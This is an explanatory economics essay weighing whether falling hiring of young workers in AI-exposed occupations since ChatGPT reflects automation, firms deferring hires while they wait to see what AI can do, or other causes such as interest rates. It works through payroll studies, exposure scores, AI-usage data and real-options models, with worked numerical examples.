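# Why hiring has fallen in AI-exposed occupations: automation, firms waiting on AI, or other causes

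## What has fallen, and how exposure to AI is measured

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, US employers have hired fewer people into occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as software development and customer service. The fall is clearest among workers in their early twenties. Economists disagree about its cause. AI may already do work that firms used to give to beginners. Firms may be delaying hiring until they know what AI will be able to do. Or other shocks may have hit the same occupations at about the same time, chiefly higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and the spread of remote work.

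### Few layoffs, little hiring

The labor market as a whole does not look like one in which machines are displacing people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The bureau also reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous twelve months, and it cut its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs. Economists found the report confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). Part of the explanation is that the unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work, as well as when they find it. In the survey of households, unemployment fell by 200,000 people in November while employment rose by only 22,000, so the labor force, which includes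 only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by the difference.

Layoffs were near historic lows in October, at 1% of employment, according to Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Hiring is also low. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports 5.4 million hires in October and 5.2 million separations, which are all departures from jobs, including quits, layoffs and retirements. Economists at Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Hires and separations have both risen since February, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.8 million hires and 5.0 million separations in its *Job Openings and Labor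 Turnover* (2026).

Such a market is easier for people who already have jobs than for people looking for their first. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026). That was down from 5.6% in March 2026 but well above the 3.6% of March 2019. The rate for all graduates aged 25 and over was 2.5% in September. Another 42.5% of the recent graduates were working in jobs that do not usually require a degree.

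Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, according to the payroll records behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

### Employment, hires and postings

These figures describe different things, and a good deal of the disagreement among economists comes from comparing one kind with another. Employment is a stock, the number of people who hold a job on a given date. Hires and separations are flows, and they change the stock:

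employment now = employment a month ago + hires − separations

Employers made 5.4 million hires in October and had 5.2 million separations, a net gain of about 0.2 million. Allowing for rounding, this is consistent with the bureau's current estimate that employers added 144,000 jobs that month.

Employment is a stock that responds slowly to changes in hiring, so it is a poor guide to when hiring fell. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 30 of them leave the group, because they quit, change occupation or turn 26, and employers hire 30 others. Then hiring drops by a fifth, to 24 a year, and stays there. If 30% of the group continues to leave each year, employment falls to 94 after one year and about 90 after two, then drifts down to 80. An economist who looked only at employment would date the drop in hiring too late or think that hiring was still falling.

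Nobody in this example lost a job. Workers leave the youngest age band just by getting older, so the band needs a steady supply of new hires, and any hiring slowdown appears there before it appears among workers of 45. Both AI and a rise in interest rates would therefore produce a fall in employment that begins with the young.

Hires respond faster but depend on how many people leave. When fewer workers leave, firms have fewer jobs to refill, so hires fall even at a firm that wants to keep the same number of staff. Quits were down to 2.1% of employment in October. Low layoffs, by contrast, can hide a fall in demand for workers, because a firm can reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave.

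Job postings show changes earliest because they record what employers intend to do. They also include job titles and often the experience required. The official turnover survey has neither, and instead breaks its totals down by industry and workplace size. But postings don't always lead to hires. Openings rose by 214,000 in October, with increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services, the white-collar fields that Irwin describes as most vulnerable to AI, yet the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. In November, employment in financial activities, the broader sector that includes finance and insurance, was 129,000 below its May 2025 peak.

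The official count of job openings covers positions open on the last business day of the month. If firms become choosier and take longer to fill each post, the count rises even when they create no new jobs. Researchers also use online job advertisements for their detail, but one advertisement may represent ten hires or none, and a firm that recruits on campus may not advertise at all.

In *What is really happening to jobs?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal compared unemployment across five groups of occupations, or quintiles, ranked from least to most exposed to AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This is decent evidence against mass displacement of experienced workers, but much weaker evidence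 about beginners. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it doesn't count a graduate who trained as a programmer but was never hired as one as an unemployed programmer.

### Rating tasks

AI exposure means how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Most studies of hiring take their scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who worked from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through some 19,000 tasks. Human raters, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, gave each task one of three ratings:

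- E1, if a language model alone could cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality;
- E2, if the model alone could not, but software built on top of it could;
- E0, if neither would save that much time, or if quality would suffer.

The usual score, written β, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half:

β = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

The half weight stands for the extra investment that the added software requires. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation weigh twice as much as supplemental ones. Here is an invented occupation, a claims analyst at an insurance company, with ten tasks:

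| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to policyholders | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 |
| Summarize claim files | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 |
| Write up the reasons for a decision | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 |
| Check claims against policy records | 2 (core) | E2 | 1 |
| Work out payments from the claims database | 2 (core) | E2 | 1 |
| Interview claimants in person | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 |
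| Update the claims database | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Sort photographs of damage | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Inspect damaged property | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Appear at hearings | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | | **9** |

The analyst's exposure score is 9/16, or about 0.56. With equal weights it would be 0.50. Counting only the E1 tasks gives a lower bound of 0.38, and counting E2 tasks in full gives an upper bound of 0.75, so the score depends heavily on how one counts tasks that need software somebody still has to build. The average occupation scored much lower, at 0.30 with the human raters and 0.34 with GPT-4.

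Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure to include work that AI would help a person do as well as work it would take over, so a score of 0.56 does not mean that 56% of the job is about to disappear. They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and the human raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations. Barbers came out with fairly high exposure. The humans and GPT-4 agreed 65.6% of the time on the β measure, though their rankings of whole occupations were close. The ratings date from 2023 and describe that year's models. Later models do more, and the kind of software that an E2 rating presupposes is now on the market, so applying the same rubric today would raise the ratings of many tasks, probably not by the same amount in every occupation.

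The scores are good for ranking occupations, which is how most studies use them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab ranks more than 730 occupations and divides them into quintiles, each with a fifth of the occupations but not necessarily a fifth of the workers. The most exposed quintile holds 38.3% of employment in the lab's sample, and the least exposed holds 6.4%. SIEPR's quintiles use a different score, which Felten, Raj and Seamans built in 2021, before ChatGPT, by linking what AI could do to the abilities each occupation requires.

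### Records of actual use

Exposure can also be measured from how people use AI, rather than from ratings of what it could do. The Anthropic Economic Index, from the company that makes the AI model Claude, matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and adds up the use for each occupation. Anthropic also labels conversations "automation" if the user hands over a whole task and "augmentation" if the user works through the task with the model.

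If 1,000 conversations match the claims analyst's tasks and the user delegates the task outright in 600 of them, the occupation's automation ratio is 0.6. Six delegated tasks in ten conversations would give the same ratio, so it measures how people use Claude for these tasks but not how much they use it. Economists use "automation" to mean that AI does work a firm would otherwise have hired someone to do, and Anthropic's label does not establish that. A person may delegate a report to Claude that nobody would otherwise have written. The conversation also does not reveal the user's job, so a student's coding exercise can count toward software development.

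Occupations can rank quite differently on AI use and AI exposure. In a review of the research, Brookings, a Washington think tank, points to several clerical and office-administration occupations that score high on exposure and low on use. Whether to count these as "AI jobs" depends on which explanation is being tested. If AI is already replacing workers, hiring should fall where people use it. But if employers are reacting to what they expect AI to do, hiring could fall in clerical work before anyone there adopts it.

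### Comparing exposed and less exposed groups

If hiring fell after ChatGPT in occupations with high exposure scores, that alone is almost no evidence that AI was the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young graduates, who tend to work in exposed occupations, but also among young workers without a degree, who mostly do not, which suggests a cause that affected both groups.

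The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally. The invented figures below show yearly hires of young workers, with 2022 set to 100, for less exposed occupations and for two hypothetical versions of the exposed ones.

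| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed | 96 | 98 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 |
| Exposed, version A | 96 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 91 |
| Gap, version A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| Exposed, version B | 104 | 102 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 91 |
| Gap, version B | +8 | +4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 |

From 2022 to 2025, hires fell by 9 in exposed occupations and rose by 3 in less exposed ones. The difference-in-differences estimate is −9 − 3 = −12 in both versions.

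An event study makes the same comparison separately for each period before and after the event. The gap rows show these comparisons. In version A, the groups move together until 2022 and then diverge. In version B, the gap was already changing by 4 points a year before ChatGPT existed, and it continued at the same pace afterwards. Economists call such earlier movement a pre-trend. The method assumes that, without the event, the exposed group would have moved in step with the other group. In version B that assumption is false, and the −12 is a continuation of the earlier trend.

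If the gap between more and less exposed occupations was flat before ChatGPT's release, that supports AI as the cause of later changes but does not prove it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. Yearly data cannot separate the effects of the two events, and neither can monthly data if firms took most of a year to respond to the higher rates.

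The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. The first comparison removes causes that affect all graduates, and the second removes causes that affect all young people entering the job market now. They found no significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This result limits how large a recent shock to graduates as a whole can have been. It is less informative about beginners in the most exposed occupations, who are only some of those graduates, and there could still be an effect too small for the survey to detect.

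### Why one correlation fits every explanation

The automation explanation is that AI already does work firms would otherwise have hired people to do, and that this hurts beginners because so much of their work is drafting, summarizing and writing routine code. The deferral explanation is that AI doesn't do the work yet, but firms delay hiring because they expect it to make new employees unprofitable, or because they are unsure whether it will and would rather wait than commit to a salary and years of training.

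The other explanations don't involve AI. Higher interest rates from 2022 made expansion more expensive, just as companies that had over-hired during the pandemic boom were looking for ways to shrink. Remote work slows the learning that beginners used to do beside experienced colleagues, which makes them less attractive to hire for jobs done from home.

All four explanations predict that hiring falls most in occupations with high exposure scores, because high scores go to a particular kind of job. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rises with pay, and with programming and writing skills. No workers in occupations that need the least preparation had more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% of workers in occupations at the second-highest preparation level. Highly exposed jobs are largely office jobs done at a computer, which makes them open to language models but also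 easy to do from home and common in the companies that hired most heavily in 2021. Exposed occupations may also differ from the rest in their exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, according to Brookings.

More than one explanation can also be true at once. A software company could have hired too many developers in 2021, stopped hiring when borrowing costs rose in 2022, found by 2024 that its remaining staff could do the junior work with AI, and then delayed its 2026 hiring until it had seen the next models. Its developers would have been in the top quintile of AI exposure throughout, so an economist who compared them with home health aides would measure a single fall in hiring that combined the effects of all these causes.

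## The case that AI is already doing the work

If AI already does the work that firms used to give to beginners, firms need fewer beginners and can reduce their number just by hiring less. The main evidence for this automation explanation comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records to track monthly employment by age and occupation. The canaries are young workers, who may feel the effects of AI first. The three Stanford researchers published the study in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026, with data through June 2026.

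The study reports six facts:

1. Payrolls show no widespread loss of jobs to AI.
2. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of young workers elsewhere. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has kept widening.
4. It comes from fewer hires and not from more departures.
5. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.
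6. Base pay has barely moved.

Most of these facts describe a fall in demand for beginners that could have any of several causes. Only the fifth comes close to a test of whether automation is the cause, because it uses records of what people do with AI.

### The payroll sample

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only full-time workers under 70. That left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, enough to follow groups as narrow as 23-year-old accountants from one month to the next. Official household surveys interview too few people to do this.

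Because the set of firms is fixed, employment in the sample can't rise or fall just because ADP wins or loses a client. But the sample leaves out every firm that opened or closed during those years, so a job that moved from an old company to a startup looks like a lost job. Firms that survive also tend to grow faster. Employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth of national payrolls. Compared with the economy as a whole, the sample has a larger share of large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations.

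Job titles are a weaker part of the data. ADP sorts more than 7,000 standardized titles into official occupations, but about 30% of the workers have no title on record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled each gap with the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there was none, the next later one. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 12% with the gaps filled this way and by 8% with them left empty. One plausible reason for the difference is that using later titles can add workers to the count for November 2022 but not to the count for June 2026, when the records end. That would lower measured growth in every quintile, so it should distort the size of the fall more than the gap between exposed and other occupations. Employment in the least exposed quintiles grew with either method.

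### How the 19% is worked out

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, a modest difference. The most exposed quintile includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and receptionists. The least exposed quintile includes janitors, home health aides and people who move freight by hand.

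Among workers aged 22 to 25 the difference is much larger. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If November 2022 is set to 1, the two groups now stand at 0.89 and 1.10, and

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations. About half of that shortfall is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that exposed occupations missed.

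The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations barely affects total employment because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks a nearly identical sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI. That group was roughly 4% of all workers, so a 19% shortfall in it equals a little under 1% of all jobs in the sample.

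The 19% also depends on where young people went instead. If a graduate who would have become a customer service representative takes a warehouse job, the comparison counts that graduate twice, as a loss to the exposed occupations and as a gain to the others. Out of every 100 young workers in November 2022, 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 were not. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in all. If everyone missing from the exposed occupations took other jobs instead, those moves did not change the total. Without them, an even 2% decline would have left 56 young workers in exposed occupations, so the true shortfall would be 9%. If nobody moved, it is 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how many workers switch between exposure groups, but that does not cover people who never got into an exposed occupation.

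They also regressed each occupation's change in employment on its exposure quintile. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. It was 4.8 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and between 1.4 points lower and 3.1 points higher for workers over 30. Only the difference for the youngest group was statistically significant.

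The result does not depend on software developers, the usual example. In a larger sample of firms, the gap for the youngest workers was 19.3 points. It was still 19.0 points after Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped all computer occupations, and 16.6 after they dropped technology firms. Five other measures of AI exposure gave similar results, with young workers' employment down by 10% to 13% in the most exposed quintile.

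### Is the gap still growing?

The first version of the study had a headline relative decline of 13%, based on data to July 2025. The November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised it to 16%, based on data to September. These figures are not directly comparable with the 19%, which does not control for shocks that hit all of a firm's staff equally. The earlier estimates removed such shocks by using regressions that compared more and less exposed staff within the same firm.

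On the simple measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points, not six, in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer this measure because it involves no modeling choices. That is a fair reason, though the within-firm estimates had also become more sensitive to how the data were processed.

The decline has continued. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "it's not going away." In July 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th straight month of year-over-year decline, according to ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

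Two details in Richardson's figures complicate the AI explanation. Young workers' employment in the least exposed jobs was flat over the past year, after growing since 2022, and AI is not an obvious reason for that. The gap over the past year was also wider among workers aged 26 to 30 than among young workers. Employment in the older group fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and grew by 1.8% in the least exposed. Some of this may reflect earlier weak hiring, since people whom firms didn't hire at 23 in 2023 are now 26.

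### Fewer hires and no more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker joins a firm's payroll from one month to the next, and a separation when a worker leaves it. For each age group and exposure quintile, they add up hires and separations over twelve months and divide each total by the group's headcount a year earlier to get annual rates.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, at every age and every level of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. If firms were dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, separations should have fallen less in the most exposed occupations, or risen. Hiring rates, however, diverged between the quintiles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether more workers were aging out of the youngest group or moving to occupations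 in another quintile, and neither had changed enough to matter. They do cite a California Policy Lab report that points the other way, with signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

An absence of layoffs is only weak evidence against the automation explanation, because a firm can automate work without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurer has 12 junior claims analysts, and each year a third of them quit or are promoted. It normally hires 4 replacements. Then it buys software that drafts letters and summarizes files, and finds that 9 analysts can handle the same number of claims. When 4 leave that year, the insurer hires only one. It pays no severance and keeps the remaining analysts, who know its systems. Its junior employment falls by a quarter, but its hiring that year falls by three quarters.

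The next year 3 of the 9 leave and the insurer hires 3. So if the software stays as it is, hiring recovers most of the way and employment settles at its new level. Young employment would keep falling for three years or more only if something kept changing, such as AI taking over more of the work each year or more firms adopting it. Both have happened since 2022, so the steadily widening gap is consistent with automation. It is also consistent with a recruitment freeze that firms extend each year.

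A general hiring slowdown might also reduce young workers' employment most in exposed occupations, whatever AI could do, because of the age at which people start these jobs. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and the youngest age group consists largely of new hires. Warehouse workers can start at 18 and may have several years in the job by 22. Older workers' employment depends much less on new hiring, so its stability is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks.

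Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this objection by noting that a similar gap appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among workers aged 18 to 21. In both cases, people enter more and less exposed jobs at similar ages. This is a good answer, although the sample of 18-to-21-year-olds is small and its employment figures fluctuate.

### Why beginners would lose work first

The study's explanation depends on the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules, programming syntax or insurance policy terms. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and watching others. For example, an experienced claims analyst may sense which disputes will end up in court without being able to explain exactly how.

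Language models learn largely from text, so they should be best at applying codified knowledge, the kind that can be written down. New graduates offer mostly the same kind of knowledge, because formal education teaches it and they have had little time to learn on the job. If AI substitutes for codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge, which comes from experience, more useful, then it makes beginners less valuable to employers and experienced workers more valuable.

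The way firms organize work also makes beginners easier to replace with AI. Beginners often get tasks whose results somebody else can check, such as a first draft, a reconciled account or a small piece of code. A senior colleague has to review the result whether a beginner or AI produced it, so a firm that uses AI does much the same reviewing and saves a salary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent theoretical work by the economists Enrique Ide, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo for the idea that AI removes the checkable work that used to justify hiring beginners, while experienced staff get more done. Firms also recover part of the cost of training beginners from the routine work they do while they learn. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms have to recover the cost later, after many of the trainees have left for other firms.

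None of this guarantees that hiring falls. When workers in an occupation become more productive, their output gets cheaper, and customers may buy so much more of it that firms need more workers. AI could also help beginners more than experts, by giving them advice they would otherwise need years to pick up. Theory gives a reason to look for losses among the young, but it takes data to establish whether they occur.

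Brynjolfsson and colleagues had one of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini, read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for how much the job relies on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. They averaged the scores within each occupation and split the occupations into high and low on each scale. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge. Among older workers, employment grew faster in occupations high in tacit knowledge.

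The first result stops being statistically significant once the economists control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it may reflect something that happened to graduates' jobs in general. The result for experienced workers and tacit knowledge remains significant with the same control.

The scores are also not fully independent of AI exposure. The instructions to the model listed programming, recording information and analyzing data as examples of codified knowledge and skill. Occupations that rely on programming also rank high on AI exposure, so the codified score partly repeats the exposure ranking.

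### Where people delegate to AI

A better test uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which divides Claude conversations into automation, where people delegate tasks to the AI, and augmentation, where they collaborate with it (Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this "complementary" use). If AI is replacing beginners, their employment should fall most in occupations where automation is more common, and less or not at all in those where augmentation is.

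The three measures in the index overlap, because occupations with a lot of automating use also tend to have a lot of use overall. So the economists put automating, complementary and overall use into one regression, where each coefficient compares occupations that differ on one measure and are alike on the other two. For each kind of use, the table shows the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of that use. A standard deviation measures how much occupations typically differ from the average.

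| Age | Automating use | Complementary use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50+ | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

*Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. AI use is from the index's March 2025 release.*

Among the youngest workers, employment growth was almost 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. The gap shrinks with each older age group and is close to zero for workers over 40. With later releases of the index, from September 2025 to April 2026, the gap was 8.4 points for the youngest group and shrank with age in much the same way. Those releases also cover businesses that connect Claude to their own software, while the March release covered only people using the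 Claude app.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers fell where people delegate tasks to AI and held steady where they use AI as a collaborator. They call this their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is the finding in their study that is hardest to explain by other causes. Higher interest rates may well have hurt office jobs, and remote work may well have hurt beginners, but neither gives an obvious reason for this difference.

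Still, the test is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Complementary use is associated with higher employment only among workers over 40. For beginners it makes no measurable difference, so the study doesn't show that working alongside AI protects them. Some rankings are also odd. General maintenance and repair workers rank among the occupations with the most complementary use and the least automating use, though Claude seems unlikely to have changed their work much. When few conversations match an occupation, a handful can decide where it ranks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their simpler comparisons without the occupations that had little use, and the results were similar.

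A more serious difficulty is that the index records how people used Claude in 2025 and 2026, when the fall in young employment was already well under way. If a department had stopped hiring juniors in 2023 because of its budget, the remaining staff would have had good reason to give AI the drafting that juniors would have done two years later. Automating use would then be highest where young employment had fallen most, even though AI had not caused the fall.

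A comparison between states agrees with the regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most use and by much less in the states with the least. The high-use states probably differ from the rest in other ways too, such as their mix of industries. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be more convincing, but the firms in the ADP data are anonymous, so the economists could not match them to records of AI adoption.

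### Pay has barely moved

When demand for a group of workers falls, there is usually downward pressure on their pay. But in the ADP records, inflation-adjusted base pay changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers.

Average pay can hide a cut in what a firm offers. If the firm stops hiring beginners, the young staff who remain have been there longer and earn more, which pushes the average up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and people who had just joined one. Pay for those who stayed grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay showed no clear relation to exposure.

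One possible reason is that automation can move pay in either direction. Economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have argued that the direction depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise even as employment falls. If it takes over the difficult ones, more people can do the job and pay falls. AI may be doing both. A simpler possibility is that firms change hiring faster than they change pay. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so firms could have cut beginners' total pay without the records showing it.

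Flat pay is weak evidence that AI is the cause, since any fall in demand for workers would leave pay flat if salaries adjust slowly. But it suggests that the problem wasn't a shortage of young applicants, because firms would probably have responded to one by raising starting salaries in exposed jobs.

### What the economists claim, and what waiting would look like

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as "early, descriptive indicators", not causal estimates. Chandar (2026) is blunter in a set of slides, *AI and Labor Market Trends*: "Correlations, not causal". Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also become more careful in their wording. In the abstract of their first version, they called the facts consistent with an "AI revolution" that was starting to have a "significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers. The 2026 paper says only that the results are consistent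 with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, gives reasons for and against attributing the gap to AI. The reasons for are that the gap is linked to the use of AI for automation, is concentrated among young workers, and kept widening after interest rates peaked. It also remained after controls for interest-rate exposure and remote work. The reasons against are that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, exposed and other occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample does.

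Even if AI is the cause, it may not be doing the work yet. Suppose that the insurer with 12 junior analysts has bought no software this time. Four analysts leave. The managers have read that AI will soon be able to handle routine claims, and they don't want to spend two years training people for work that may disappear, so they hire only one replacement. The payroll records are the same as in the earlier example: four departures, one hire, no layoffs, and a junior staff of 9. Starting pay doesn't change either, because the insurer still has to offer the going rate to the one person it hires.

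The link with automating use doesn't show that AI is already doing the work, because deferral could also cut hiring most in the same occupations. A manager who wants to know which jobs AI will take over would look first at the tasks that people already delegate to it. In the insurer example, if AI is doing the work of the three missing analysts, the remaining 9 get through as many claims as 12 did. If the insurer is waiting, claims pile up, the remaining staff work longer hours, or senior analysts do the drafting themselves. Payroll records can't be used to tell these cases apart because they don't include how many claims were settled or who settled them.

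## The case that firms are waiting to see what AI will do

Delaying hiring makes sense only if a hire is costly to undo. An insurer that hires one analyst instead of four while it waits for AI software loses the work the other three would have done in the meantime. If hiring and dismissing people cost nothing, the insurer would do better to hire all four now and let them go when the software arrived.

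Hiring a junior employee is partly an investment, like buying a building or a machine. The firm pays first, earns the money back over several years, and loses much of it if circumstances change early on. Before a new analyst settles a first claim, for example, an insurer pays to advertise the job and its managers spend time on interviews. Then come months of training, when a senior colleague has to check everything the analyst does. If the job disappears, the insurer can't recover any of these costs, which economists call sunk costs, and it may have to pay severance as well. Most of a salary isn't sunk, because it pays for work as the analyst does it, but part of the pay in a beginner's first months is, since beginners often produce less than they earn.

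### Why a firm might put off a profitable hire

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) why a firm may do better to delay an investment even when the expected return exceeds the cost. If the firm can't reverse the decision and expects to know more later, investing now has to be better than waiting to decide next year with more information.

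Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is based on a comparison between investments and financial options. The holder of an option may buy a share at a set price but doesn't have to, and buying early means giving up the chance to see where the price goes. A firm that fills a vacancy similarly gives up the chance to decide later, so the new employee has to bring in enough to cover the cost of the hire and make up for losing that chance.

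Samuel Bentolila and Giuseppe Bertola applied this reasoning to workers in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (1990), a study of European labor markets. In their model, firms that must pay to dismiss people hire more cautiously in good times but also dismiss fewer people in bad times. The second effect is larger, so average employment rises slightly. Costly dismissals can therefore produce a market with little hiring and few layoffs, with little or no loss of jobs.

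*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Nicholas Bloom, 2009) simulates a sudden rise in uncertainty across an economy. In the simulation, firms pause investment and hiring. Employment falls because firms don't replace workers who leave, then rebounds quickly once the uncertainty passes and firms make the hires they had put off.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has one vacancy for a beginner. It can hire now, or wait a year and hire only if AI has not taken over the job. Recruiting and training cost $30,000 up front, and the employee then brings in $20,000 a year after pay. With probability *p*, AI takes over the job after year one, so that income stops and the firm pays $10,000 in severance. Otherwise the job lasts five years. For simplicity, a dollar next year is worth the same as a dollar now.

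| | AI does not arrive | AI arrives after year one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | −30 + 5 × 20 = 70 | −30 + 20 − 10 = −20 | 70 − 90*p* |
| Wait a year | −30 + 4 × 20 = 50 | 0 | 50 − 50*p* |

The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.5. Hiring now remains profitable on average until *p* reaches 70/90, or about 0.78.

| *p* | Hire now | Wait | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 40 | Hires |
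| 0.4 | 34 | 30 | Hires |
| 0.6 | 16 | 20 | Waits, although hiring now would be profitable |
| 0.7 | 7 | 15 | Waits, although hiring now would be profitable |
| 0.8 | −2 | 10 | Waits, and would refuse to hire even if it were now or never |

At *p* = 0.6, a firm that waits gives up the first year's yield of 20 but avoids a 60% chance of losing 40 (the 30 it spent on the hire and 10 in severance). Avoiding that loss is worth 24 on average, so waiting leaves the firm 4 better off, which is the option value of waiting.

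In general, the firm hires now if 20 is more than 40*p*. The employee's yield in years two to five does not affect this comparison. If those years yielded 40 each instead of 20, hiring now would be worth 48 instead of 16 at *p* = 0.6, but waiting would be worth 52, so the firm would still wait. The timing of the decision depends on how bad the bad outcome is, because a firm that waits can still get most of the benefit of the good one. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". Telling managers how valuable their trainees will be if AI disappoints would therefore do little to speed up hiring.

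Removing the uncertainty while keeping the average the same shows whether the firm waits because of uncertainty or because of gloomy expectations. After year one, the employee brings in 80 with probability 0.4 and costs 10 with probability 0.6, an average of 26. If the firm instead knew for certain that the figure would be 26, hiring now would still be worth −30 + 20 + 26 = 16. Waiting a year would mean paying 30 to get 26, a loss of 4, so the firm would hire at once. The average payoff is the same in both cases, so the firm waited only because of the uncertainty.

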